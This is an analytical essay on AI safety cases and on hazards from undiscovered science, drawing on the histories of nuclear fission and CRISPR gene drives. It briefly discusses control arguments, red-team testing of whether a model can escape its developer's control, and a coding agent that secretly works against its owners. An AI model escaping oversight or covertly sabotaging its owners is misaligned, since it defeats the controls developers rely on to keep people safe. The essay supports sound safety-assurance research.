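# Safety cases and hazards from scientific discoveries not yet made

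## What does it mean for a safety case to bound a hazard?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as starting up a reactor. The company that builds or runs the system makes the argument, and a regulator or another independent reviewer looks for flaws in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international standard in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

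Most safety cases deal with hazards that science already understands, such as burning fuel, cracking metal and operator error. An advanced AI system that can do research might also help cause harm through a fact, method or phenomenon that nobody had discovered when the developer wrote the case. Whether a safety case can put a limit on that kind of harm depends on how its argument works.

Safety cases grew out of British nuclear regulation. A fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, as NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* describes. Licences under the 1965 Act require operators to produce safety cases and, according to the regulator ONR, to review them periodically. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that the offshore oil industry adopted them after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988.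 Adoption for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, dates from 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published a framework in *Safety Cases* that March. The British government's AI safety institute, AISI, also began a research programme that year, and could already cite versions of the idea in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

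*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, arguments and evidence. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. The paper's example is an annual probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including for how long.

Many safety cases lay out their reasoning in a notation made up of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim in question.

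Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model, and its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. No single test could show that, so the company splits the claim into hazards that it can examine one at a time:

- The model does not enable an amateur to carry out a serious cyberattack. Evidence: it fails a set of hacking exercises.
- The model does not help anyone to make a chemical or biological weapon. Evidence: in a trial, novices who use it do no better than novices with a search engine.
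- The model cannot escape the company's control. Evidence: testers who try to bring about an escape fail.

Even if all three claims are true, the top claim does not follow, because there might be a fourth hazard. It follows only with an extra premise, the completeness claim, that every relevant hazard is on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept such a step as deductive (the smaller claims guarantee the larger one) only where there is evidence that the list is complete. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, include the same premise at the top level of their argument and also require that individually acceptable risks not add up to an unacceptable total.

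Probabilities make the size of the gap visible. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the yearly chances of a catastrophe through each of the three listed hazards. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P(anything else).

Suppose the company adopts the threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year from Buhl and colleagues and somehow shows that each of the three listed hazards stays below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Together, the three contribute at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. The company must then show that everything it did not think of contributes less than 4 × 10⁻⁸, and none of its hacking exercises or novice trials provides evidence about that number.

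A developer can make any list complete by adding "everything else" as the last entry, much as Goemans and colleagues pair conventional cyberattacks with novel ones in their template. The list then has no logical gaps, but the difficulty remains in the last entry, which has no obvious test.

Lists of hazards can fail even where the science is old. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished shortly before. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, concludes in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the case missed obvious risks and left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. He also warns against the stock phrase "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated",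 because it can hide a weak mitigation argument. The phrase also covers only identified hazards, so it can be true even when the list is very short.

The list of hazards is less reliable for AI. A classical safety case assumes that engineers have analysed all the hazards of a system they designed to a specification, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do after training it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) finds that developers' published frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Many of those frameworks concentrate on a few capabilities, such as help with weapons or with AI research, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Hazards are also harder to list for a system that does not exist yet.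 *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI coding agent that secretly works against its owners with a future superintelligence, and judges the routes to harm much easier to enumerate for the coding agent.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case may be false, or why its evidence may not support it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater rebutting if it is evidence against the claim, such as somebody getting the company's model to carry out a real attack. An undercutting defeater removes the claim's support without showing that the claim is false, for instance because the hacking exercises were much easier than real hacking. Both sorts also affect the claims above. In the procedure of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), once a claim loses its support, so does every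 claim above it, including the top one.

Reviewers have been trying to make the search for defeaters more systematic. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters from actual cases into seven broad categories. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with fields for the claim it affects, the people who reviewed it, the event that would trigger it and the risk that remains after mitigation. These tools are useful for defeaters that somebody has thought of, but reviewers can't fill in a card for a phenomenon that nobody has discovered.

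This creates a problem under the standard that Bloomfield and Rushby set for believing a safety case at all. They allow residual doubts if the people responsible know about each one, have examined it and have consciously decided what to do about it. The standard isn't met when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. A strict reading would therefore rule out every safety case for an open-ended system. A more workable reading lets a developer write down the general doubt ("science we don't have yet may matter here") and decide what to do about it. That is more honest than leaving the doubt out, though it doesn't resolve it.

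Could a developer find evidence for completeness instead? Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to think about this. Evidence e is worth something for a claim c only if e is more likely when c is true than when c is false, and one measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

which is near zero for worthless evidence. Let c be the claim that the hazard list is complete, and let e be the outcome of a workshop at which experts found nothing to add. If the list is complete, the workshop comes back empty-handed for certain, so P(e | c) is 1. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the list is missing an ordinary hazard which experts would catch four times in five. P(e | not c) is then 0.2, and the measure comes to 0.67. If the missing hazard depends on undiscovered science, and experts would catch it one time in fifty, P(e | not c) is 0.98 and the measure drops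 to 0.01. So the same workshop is decent evidence against forgotten hazards and next to no evidence against undiscovered ones. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements, and prefer labels such as low, medium and high. The conclusion survives the change.)

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The evidence in the example above fits one of the categories of safety argument set out by Clymer and colleagues. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards such as monitoring would stop the harm even if the system had the capability. A trustworthiness argument is that even if the system could cause the harm despite the safeguards, it would not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth category for the far future,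 deference to credible AI advisers, and expect developers to move through the categories in order as systems grow more powerful.

A capability evaluation supports an inability argument by testing the system on a proxy task, a measurable exercise that stands in for a step towards the real harm. If the system fails the task, that counts as evidence that it could not carry out the step itself.

That inference needs its own completeness claim. The proxy tasks come from a red team, a group that thinks up ways users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe, and a strategy the red team never thought of has no proxy task. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy, so they ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who would misuse the system. This is sensible when both sides draw on the same knowledge, but much less reassuring if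 the system under test can add to that knowledge, because attackers would then have discoveries that the red team lacked when it wrote its tasks.

Control arguments have the same problem, since a red team must also list the ways around the safeguards. Trustworthiness arguments look more promising here because they depend on the system behaving well across situations rather than on a list of routes to harm. But Clymer and colleagues worry that testers may miss rare inputs and that real use may differ from the tests. Undiscovered science adds another worry, since even a perfectly well-behaved system could give an innocent user a dangerous result without the user or the company's monitors recognising the danger.

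### Bounds and estimates

An estimate of a harm is a best guess at its probability or size, and it can be too high or too low. A bound is a justified upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower. Suppose testers run a system 3,000 times and it never fails. The natural estimate of its failure rate is zero, but the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is about one in a thousand. That bound holds only if real use resembles the tests.

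Much of the AI literature states thresholds that sound like bounds but supports them with estimates. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale on which the probability of catastrophe "is estimated below an acceptable threshold", such as 0.1 per cent. Establishing the threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year by the arithmetic used for the 3,000 test runs would take some 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, so nobody will establish it from an operating record. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. That seems right as a description of the field, but it also means that "no unacceptable risk" in such a case is a considered judgement rather than a bound.

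There are two ways to get a real bound. One is to list the hazards, bound each one, add up the bounds and defend the claim that the list is complete. The other is to find a mechanism-independent bound, a limit that holds whatever process causes the harm. For example, a sealed tank that contains 100 litres of water cannot leak more than 100 litres, whether a valve fails, a seam splits or someone cuts it open, so nobody needs to list the ways it could leak. The limit does depend on other premises, namely that water doesn't appear from nowhere and that no hidden pipe refills the tank, but these are few, and an inspector can check them without having to predict how an accident might happen.

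### Three ways to depend on undiscovered science

"Undiscovered" here means that nobody has found the relevant fact, phenomenon, method or proof by the time the developer writes the safety case. A hazard can depend on such a discovery in three ways, and the requirements for a safety case are very different in each.

The mildest of these hazards is a known harm caused by a new route. Banks already fear attackers who can read their encrypted traffic, and a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers would give attackers a new way to do it. The developer can list the harm without foreseeing the route, and defenders can prepare by protecting the targets, for example by keeping replacement ciphers ready.

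Some hazards are unnoticed consequences of known science. The CRISPR gene drive, a genetic change built to spread itself through a wild population, followed from a gene-editing tool that many laboratories already used. The facts behind such hazards are already published, so a safety team could in principle complete its list of them by searching longer or more cleverly. Someone else could also use an AI system to run the same search.

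Hazards from a wholly new phenomenon, as nuclear fission was before the atomic bomb, are the hardest to bound. Even a diligent search of existing knowledge won't find them, so a claim to have identified every hazard has almost no support. A bound that doesn't depend on how the harm occurs could still hold, provided the discovery doesn't overturn the bound's premises.

Some hazards will fit more than one of these descriptions. A safety case should classify them by the hardest one, because that description determines which arguments are still available.

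A safety case can cover a limited period. Clymer and colleagues tie theirs to a "deployment window", after which the developer must make the case again, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in the tools built around the model. A developer might therefore need to claim only that no discovery will lead to a working danger before the next review, rather than that no discovery will ever make the system dangerous. How safe this narrower claim is depends on the discovery-to-capability gap, the time between a scientific discovery and the first working demonstration of the dangerous capability it enables.

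## How much warning came before the atomic bomb?

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The discovery-to-capability gap was about six and a half years, long enough for six annual reviews of a safety case. Whether that was enough warning depends on what happened in those years and on what people knew beforehand. Writers and physicists had been predicting atomic bombs for decades before fission was discovered.

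### Thirty years of talk and one good idea

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the predictions back to the first years of research on radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. By the 1920s physicists could calculate from atomic masses how much energy a nuclear reaction would release, but nobody knew how to extract useful amounts of it.

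Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of the British Association on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. A cable printed two days later in New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), left out that qualification and reported him as saying that experiments had proved the whole hope to be moonshine.

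With the qualification, the remark was sound. Physicists at Rutherford's laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), but by Rutherford's later figures only one proton in 100 million hit its target. Even with slow protons of 20,000 electronvolts each, the machine used more than 100,000 times the energy it released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Rutherford did not rule out other means. Around 1930 he had told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if somebody found a way to produce them in quantity using little energy.

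Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany earlier in 1933, read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times*. Newspapers carried the speech the day after Rutherford gave it, and according to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, the idea of a chain reaction came to Szilard soon afterwards at a traffic light in London. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight, multiplying the energy released without an accelerator.

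Hargittai's retelling also has Szilard imagining the nucleus splitting, which reads later knowledge back into 1933. In the account by Badash and colleagues, Szilard had thought of a chain reaction but didn't know which element or which nuclear reaction would sustain it. They also describe a less direct route to the idea, in which Szilard first took a scheme based on protons to Rutherford and was thrown out of his office.

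Szilard filed patents from the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. His favourite candidate for sustaining the reaction was beryllium. The physicist Edward Teller recalls on Web of Stories that atomic weights were then known so imprecisely that beryllium seemed to hold its last neutron very weakly. Beryllium failed, and so did indium. In the last days of 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann had submitted their paper on uranium on 22 December. About a month later Szilard cabled London to ignore his letter asking for the withdrawal.

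### Four years of fission that nobody recognised

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains how they missed it. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at one element after another. The nucleus usually absorbed the neutron and turned into the next element up, so uranium, element 92 and the heaviest then known, should have produced element 93. The team expected one or two new radioactive substances and found more than four. They found that one of these was not any element from 86 to 92 and concluded that it must be heavier than uranium.

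Fermi's team didn't check for much lighter elements. Physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing bigger out of a nucleus than an alpha particle, which has a charge of only two. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost at once that the uranium might have broken into several large pieces. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this was an undercutting defeater for Fermi's claim to have made a new heavy element. Fermi knew of the objection and never tested it. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Noddack had no proof. She and her husband had also damaged their reputation by wrongly claiming to have discovered element 43. The substance that Fermi took for a new heavy element turned out to be element 43, a product of fission.

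Theory seemed to support Fermi. By the standard theory of the time, a slow neutron was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split uranium into equal halves as to eject an alpha particle. That apparent bound depended on the assumption that the neutron strikes one small cluster and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed instead that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. At Christmas 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how this could split the nucleus. A heavy nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and the extra energy can make it wobble, stretch and break in two.

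Fission is therefore not a pure example of a wholly new phenomenon. Nobody had identified it, but by 1936 the formula for nuclear masses implied that splitting uranium would release about 200 million electronvolts and some spare neutrons. Two of Fermi's collaborators later suggested that physicists could have discovered fission as early as 1935. A sufficiently determined search of existing results might have found it, but the people best qualified to search were the most confident that there was nothing to find. Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for his supposed new elements, and 12 days later Hahn and Strassmann submitted the paper that showed he hadn't made them.

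### What could a hazard assessment have listed in 1937?

In a lecture in November 1936, Rutherford himself proposed a government "Prevision Committee" to work out when a discovery might harm the public, which is close to a hazard assessment. Suppose such a committee had reported on atomic energy in 1937.

- It could have listed the harm. An explosive with about a million times the energy of ordinary ones, weight for weight, was a commonplace of public lectures.
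- It could have listed a neutron chain reaction only by asking the right person. Szilard was keeping the idea quiet. Lev Landau in the Soviet Union had remarked in 1934 that a neutron reaction which released more neutrons would be enough, but he published nothing on it.
- It would have got the material wrong. Szilard was still considering indium, and uranium was a puzzle for chemists.
- It would probably have called the whole thing remote. Bohr had said in January 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed to get further away as knowledge advanced.

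Such a report couldn't have bounded the hazard, because it couldn't have put an upper limit on the chance that somebody would find a suitable reaction. It could have named a trigger for reopening the question: any finding that a reaction takes in one neutron and gives out two or more. (The defeater cards described earlier have a field for this.) Physicists began to publish such findings in March 1939, more than six years before the first bomb. But the committee could have named this trigger only if it knew about chain reactions, and Szilard made that less likely by keeping the idea secret, which he meant as a safety measure.

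Badash and colleagues argue that fission came as a shock, even after so much discussion, because every optimistic forecast assumed better versions of known processes and nobody anticipated a new phenomenon. In four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei give off electrons, protons and alpha particles, but never large fragments. The arguments of 1933 support this explanation. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, disagreed with Rutherford but thought that progress was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Both men were arguing about how often a particle would hit its target. Lawrence was closer to right about the outcome, but his method contributed little to it.

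Badash and colleagues add that scientists learn to stay close to their data and extrapolate cautiously. This habit is good for research, but it makes expert panels bad at finding hazards from discoveries not yet made.

### From the discovery to the bomb

Once the news of fission got out, people saw the possibility of a chain reaction very quickly. Szilard wrote at once that it might lead to energy, to radioactive elements and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", in words preserved in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. Robert Oppenheimer began by "proving" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the experimental signal, needed only minutes to suggest that neutrons should come out as well, and was soon talking about bombs. Ord counts Oppenheimer, Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie as reaching the idea independently within about a week, after only two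 people had reached it in the previous six years. (Two may be slightly low. John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook that January that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35.)

Frisch had just helped to explain fission, but he didn't think of a chain reaction until a colleague suggested one. He reasoned that if fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, uranium ore would already have exploded in the ground.

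The main dates after that come from Badash and colleagues, Ord, and Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Date | Event | Months after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann submit their paper | 0 |
| About the end of January 1939 | Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer separately recognise that a chain reaction may be possible | 1 |
| March–April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York publish evidence that each fission releases several neutrons (3.5 and about 2; the true average is about 2.5) | 3–4 |
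| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explain in a secret memorandum how a practical bomb could work | 15 |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee reports on the design, power and cost of a bomb | 31 |
| September 1942 | The US government gives the project top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves | 45 |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first nuclear reactor | 47 |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test explodes the first atomic bomb | 79 |

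On these dates, recognition took about 4 months, until the neutron counts of April 1939. Analysis took another 27 months, until the MAUD report, and political commitment took 14 more. Industrial production was the longest stage, taking the last 34 months. The boundaries are debatable, because governments were already paying for some of the analysis. Ord divides the same period by the American government's involvement, counting half a year with none, three years with a little and three years with a lot.

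A more determined effort could also have shortened some stages more than others, and the analysis could have gone much faster. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that Frisch and Peierls needed a few days for their memorandum, and think that a well-funded programme could have done the groundwork of 1939–42 in much less than three years. Some of the political delay was bad luck. The head of the American uranium committee filed the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, and nobody corrected this until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why there had been no reply.

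Production was much harder to speed up. The United States spent over 100 times as much in the final three years as in the previous three, employed about 125,000 people at the peak, and still needed nearly three years to build a bomb. According to Gordin, no country since has built its first bomb faster. Sixty per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, the complex in Tennessee that separated the rare uranium-235 from the common form of uranium, and about 8 per cent went to theoretical and practical science.

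So the dependable part of the warning came from the need for factories. A developer could reasonably have relied on it in 1939, provided that its safety case explained that the bomb needed a scarce material which only a huge industry could produce. The history of the atomic bomb is much less reassuring about a discovery that one laboratory or one programmer could turn into a working danger. Only the stages of recognition and analysis would remain, and in 1939 and 1940 determined people completed the essential steps of both in weeks.

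### How far the early estimates missed

Anyone who wanted to judge the danger in 1939 needed to know the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. In May of that year Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if surrounded by a layer that reflects escaping neutrons. A bomb that heavy would have been useless to an air force. Less than a year later Frisch and Peierls put the figure at "something like a pound or two".

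The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but they are probably for different designs. Ord describes Perrin's sphere as uranium-235, but Perrin was most likely working with natural uranium, which is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls assumed nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, so Perrin's estimate of tons did not apply to their design. Someone who had used his figure to argue that no aircraft could carry an atomic bomb would have mistaken a limit on one design for a limit on the hazard.

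Frisch and Peierls also erred, but in the other direction, and their estimate of a pound or two was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, most of it uranium-235, though it would have worked with less than half of that. The MAUD report was more accurate on the physics. It predicted that 10 kilograms would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb, with five or six times as much material, produced about 13,000 tons. The report's cost estimates were far too low. It estimated that a plant able to make material for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. It also underestimated the running cost of each bomb by a factor of about 70.

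Bohr made the opposite mistake, overestimating the industrial effort. He said in 1939 that building a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory, but the project's spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. Because experts made errors of this size in both directions, a safety case written in 1939 or 1940 could have quoted a respectable one for almost any conclusion. The low cost estimates also mattered, since a government that had known the true price in 1941 might never have started the project.

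### Knowing about a discovery without seeing its consequence

Germany was well placed to recognise the danger. Its chemists had discovered fission, and within a week of Joliot-Curie's neutron count of 22 April 1939, officials meeting in Berlin had decided to secure all the uranium in the country. When war broke out, Germany was the only country with a military office devoted entirely to the uses of fission.

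According to Popp and colleagues, nobody in the German programme ever worked out how a bomb would function. A bomb needs fast neutrons because a reaction driven by slow ones heats the uranium and blows it apart before much of it has fissioned. A German army report of February 1942, based on 140 secret papers, discussed slow neutrons striking uranium-235 and fast neutrons striking the common form, uranium-238, but left out fast neutrons striking uranium-235, the combination that makes a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had given nuclear explosives half a page in a 42-page paper on reactors. The army report also praised plutonium, a new element that reactors would produce and that could replace uranium-235, but the programme had done no technical work on it.

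Historians disagree about the reasons. Mark Walker argues that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the means they had. Popp and colleagues reject this and say that Germany never started a bomb programme. Either way, a group of excellent physicists knew of the discovery for more than three years without producing an analysis that had taken two people in Birmingham a few days.

An American committee was still describing bombs driven by slow neutrons in May 1941, although American scientists had attended meetings of the British MAUD committee. Soviet physicists believed that reactors needed enriched uranium until they learned otherwise from spies' reports in 1943. They had considered only uniform mixtures of fuel and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons).

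For some time after a discovery, a workshop of experts may be hardly better evidence of completeness than it was before. A safety case that relies on "no relevant discovery since the last review" therefore also needs evidence that someone has properly worked through the discoveries that did occur. That evidence would have to be the analysis itself, since the existence of a military office and secret papers turned out to be very weak evidence that anyone had done this work.

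### Two senses of "conservative"

In early February 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to keep results about chain reactions out of the journals. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, replied that if a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

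In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what the word meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Fermi's sense is the usual one in science, where a conservative researcher avoids claiming an effect before the evidence is in. Szilard's is the usual one in engineering, where a conservative designer assumes a heavier load than the bridge will probably carry. The two men could have agreed completely about the odds. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. On a simple calculation it is worth taking whenever

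pL > C.

Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. At those odds, a precaution was worth taking if the loss it could prevent was more than ten times as great as the harm done by the precaution, and an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would easily have been that great a loss.

A safety case needs to be conservative in Szilard's sense, which meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. But much of its evidence comes from scientists trained to be conservative as Fermi was, by playing down possibilities that haven't been shown. If a developer asks them whether a dangerous discovery is likely and records a cautious "there is no evidence for that", the developer has recorded a reluctance to speculate and learned very little about how large the risk might be.

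The weakness of Szilard's rule is that it sets no limit on which possible dangers to guard against. In 1934 it led him to keep a secret about beryllium, which can't sustain a chain reaction, and assuming the worst about every conceivable discovery would close most laboratories. The rule was appropriate in February 1939 because the possibility was specific and an experiment could settle it within weeks. By March the experiments had found the neutrons, Szilard and Teller had persuaded Fermi to reconsider, and the Americans were asking a journal to hold back their papers, but Joliot-Curie's team published anyway.

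### Did Szilard's foresight reduce the risk?

Szilard is the obvious example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted early, so Katja Grace examined his record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such a bomb could matter in a war with Germany. His actions were less successful. It isn't clear whether he meant his 1934 patent to keep the idea secret or to alert the military, but it did neither.

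Grace judges his later campaign for secrecy more successful. It kept many sensitive results out of print and, averaged over the ways events might have gone, probably slowed the German project. But the German project fell far behind for other reasons, so the delay may have made no difference. The campaign largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie published, prompting several governments to start their own programmes.

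In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Hargittai says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Grace finds that it led to a committee which doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord's chronology favours Grace, since the committee was short of money and badly run for three years, until the British results and Oliphant's visit brought a change.

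Fermi's mistake may have done more to delay the bomb than any of Szilard's precautions. If his team had understood their results in 1934, the race would have begun in peacetime, with Hitler already in power and many of the physicists who later worked for the Allies still in continental Europe. Pearson thinks even two years' difference would almost certainly have changed the course of the war. Hargittai reports that Szilard was also later glad not to have begun searching for the right element while he was in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first.

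## How much warning came before CRISPR gene drives?

A gene drive, unlike the atomic bomb, doesn't need factories. It is a stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of a carrier's offspring instead of the usual half, so it could spread through a wild population from a few released or escaped animals. Biologists in San Diego reported a CRISPR-based drive in fruit flies in March 2015, less than three years after the discovery that made such drives practical.

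Most researchers in the field hope to use drives against malaria, either by making mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or by reducing their numbers. But a drive could also alter or wipe out a population that nobody meant to affect.

### How a drive beats the 50 per cent rule

Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass one of them at random to each offspring. If each animal leaves two surviving offspring on average, a new gene that starts in one animal will be in about 2 × 0.5 = 1 animal a generation later. It has no tendency to spread unless it helps its carriers survive or reproduce.

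The drives discussed here encode an enzyme that cuts DNA. In an animal with one copy of the drive, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at the spot where the drive is missing. The cell repairs the break using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. If the animal then passes the drive to 97 per cent of its offspring, as the 2015 flies did, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 2 × 0.97 = 1.94 each generation while the drive is rare.

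Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population, and c the fraction of cases in which the copying succeeds. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

q′ = q + c·q(1 − q).

For an ordinary gene, c is zero and q stays constant. A drive passed to 97 per cent of offspring has c = 0.94. If it starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 24 per cent after five generations and 99.8 per cent after ten, which takes a few months in fruit flies. With the same c, a rare drive would still spread even if it left each carrier with 48 per cent fewer offspring. Real drives spread somewhat less well than the formula predicts, because cells sometimes mend the cut without copying the drive.

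### A design that waited for a part

The idea of gene drives is decades older than CRISPR. GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Gene Drive and Genetic Biocontrol Timeline* begins with a Russian geneticist who noticed skewed inheritance in fruit flies in 1928. At a 1960 meeting, two researchers proposed using skewed inheritance against pests, and in 1977 Lyttle used a drive to eliminate caged populations of fruit flies. In 2003, Austin Burt published a gene drive design based on a DNA-cutting enzyme, including a version that would make a population crash.

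Burt's design needed an enzyme that would cut any gene the designer chose, but natural enzymes of the right kind each cut only their own sequence. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, report that numerous laboratories had tried for well over a decade to make these enzymes cut other sequences, with only a few recent successes. Two other families of enzymes were easier to redirect, but the repetitive genes that encode them were unstable, so drives built with them lost effectiveness over time. Some teams got drives to work, but only in laboratory insects they had first engineered to contain the right cutting site.

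CRISPR removed this obstacle. It is an immune system that bacteria use against viruses, and its enzyme Cas9 cuts wherever the DNA matches a short guide molecule. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could choose where Cas9 cuts by changing only the guide.

The design for gene drives came nine years before the part it needed, whereas a workable bomb design came 15 months after the discovery of fission (though Szilard's idea of 1933 is a partial exception). Someone assessing hazards in 2010 was therefore much better placed than Rutherford's imagined committee in 1937. The assessor could have listed the harm, the mechanism, and the trigger for reopening the question, which was any DNA-cutting enzyme that ordinary laboratories could easily redirect. Researchers publicly described such an enzyme in 2012.

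Even so, two years passed before anyone published the connection. Esvelt and colleagues mention a likely reason. Scholars had written a good deal about the safety of drives in mosquitoes, but "few if any studies" had considered other species, because nobody could build drives in them. In effect, the list of hazards covered only drives that could be built with the tools of the day, and nobody extended it when the tools changed.

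### Publishing before building

Esvelt and his colleagues at Harvard published their paper in July 2014, describing the technology as "currently theoretical". They judged that Cas9 was highly likely to make drives work in many species, and warned that any laboratory skilled in using Cas9 could try to build a drive by substituting it into Burt's design. They proposed safeguards, including ways to limit a drive's spread and reverse its changes, and a companion article covered regulation. The group had consulted outside experts and environmental organisations, and favoured full transparency. Three of the four authors declared that they had filed for a patent on such drives.

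The openness followed some hesitation. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Kevin Esvelt kept the idea to himself for a month and didn't tell even his supervisor. (The same article has his group actually making a drive at this stage, which doesn't fit the paper's own description of the technology.)

Szilard had chosen to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. The case for openness was stronger in 2014, because every component of a CRISPR gene drive had already been published and the most likely early accident would involve researchers who didn't realise their insects could change a wild population.

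Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, independently developed the same technique, which they called the mutagenic chain reaction. It was useful for everyday genetics research, which often requires flies with a mutation in both copies of a gene because many mutations otherwise have no visible effect. The technique produced such flies in about 25 days. They also recognised the danger and considered not publishing, but published in March 2015.

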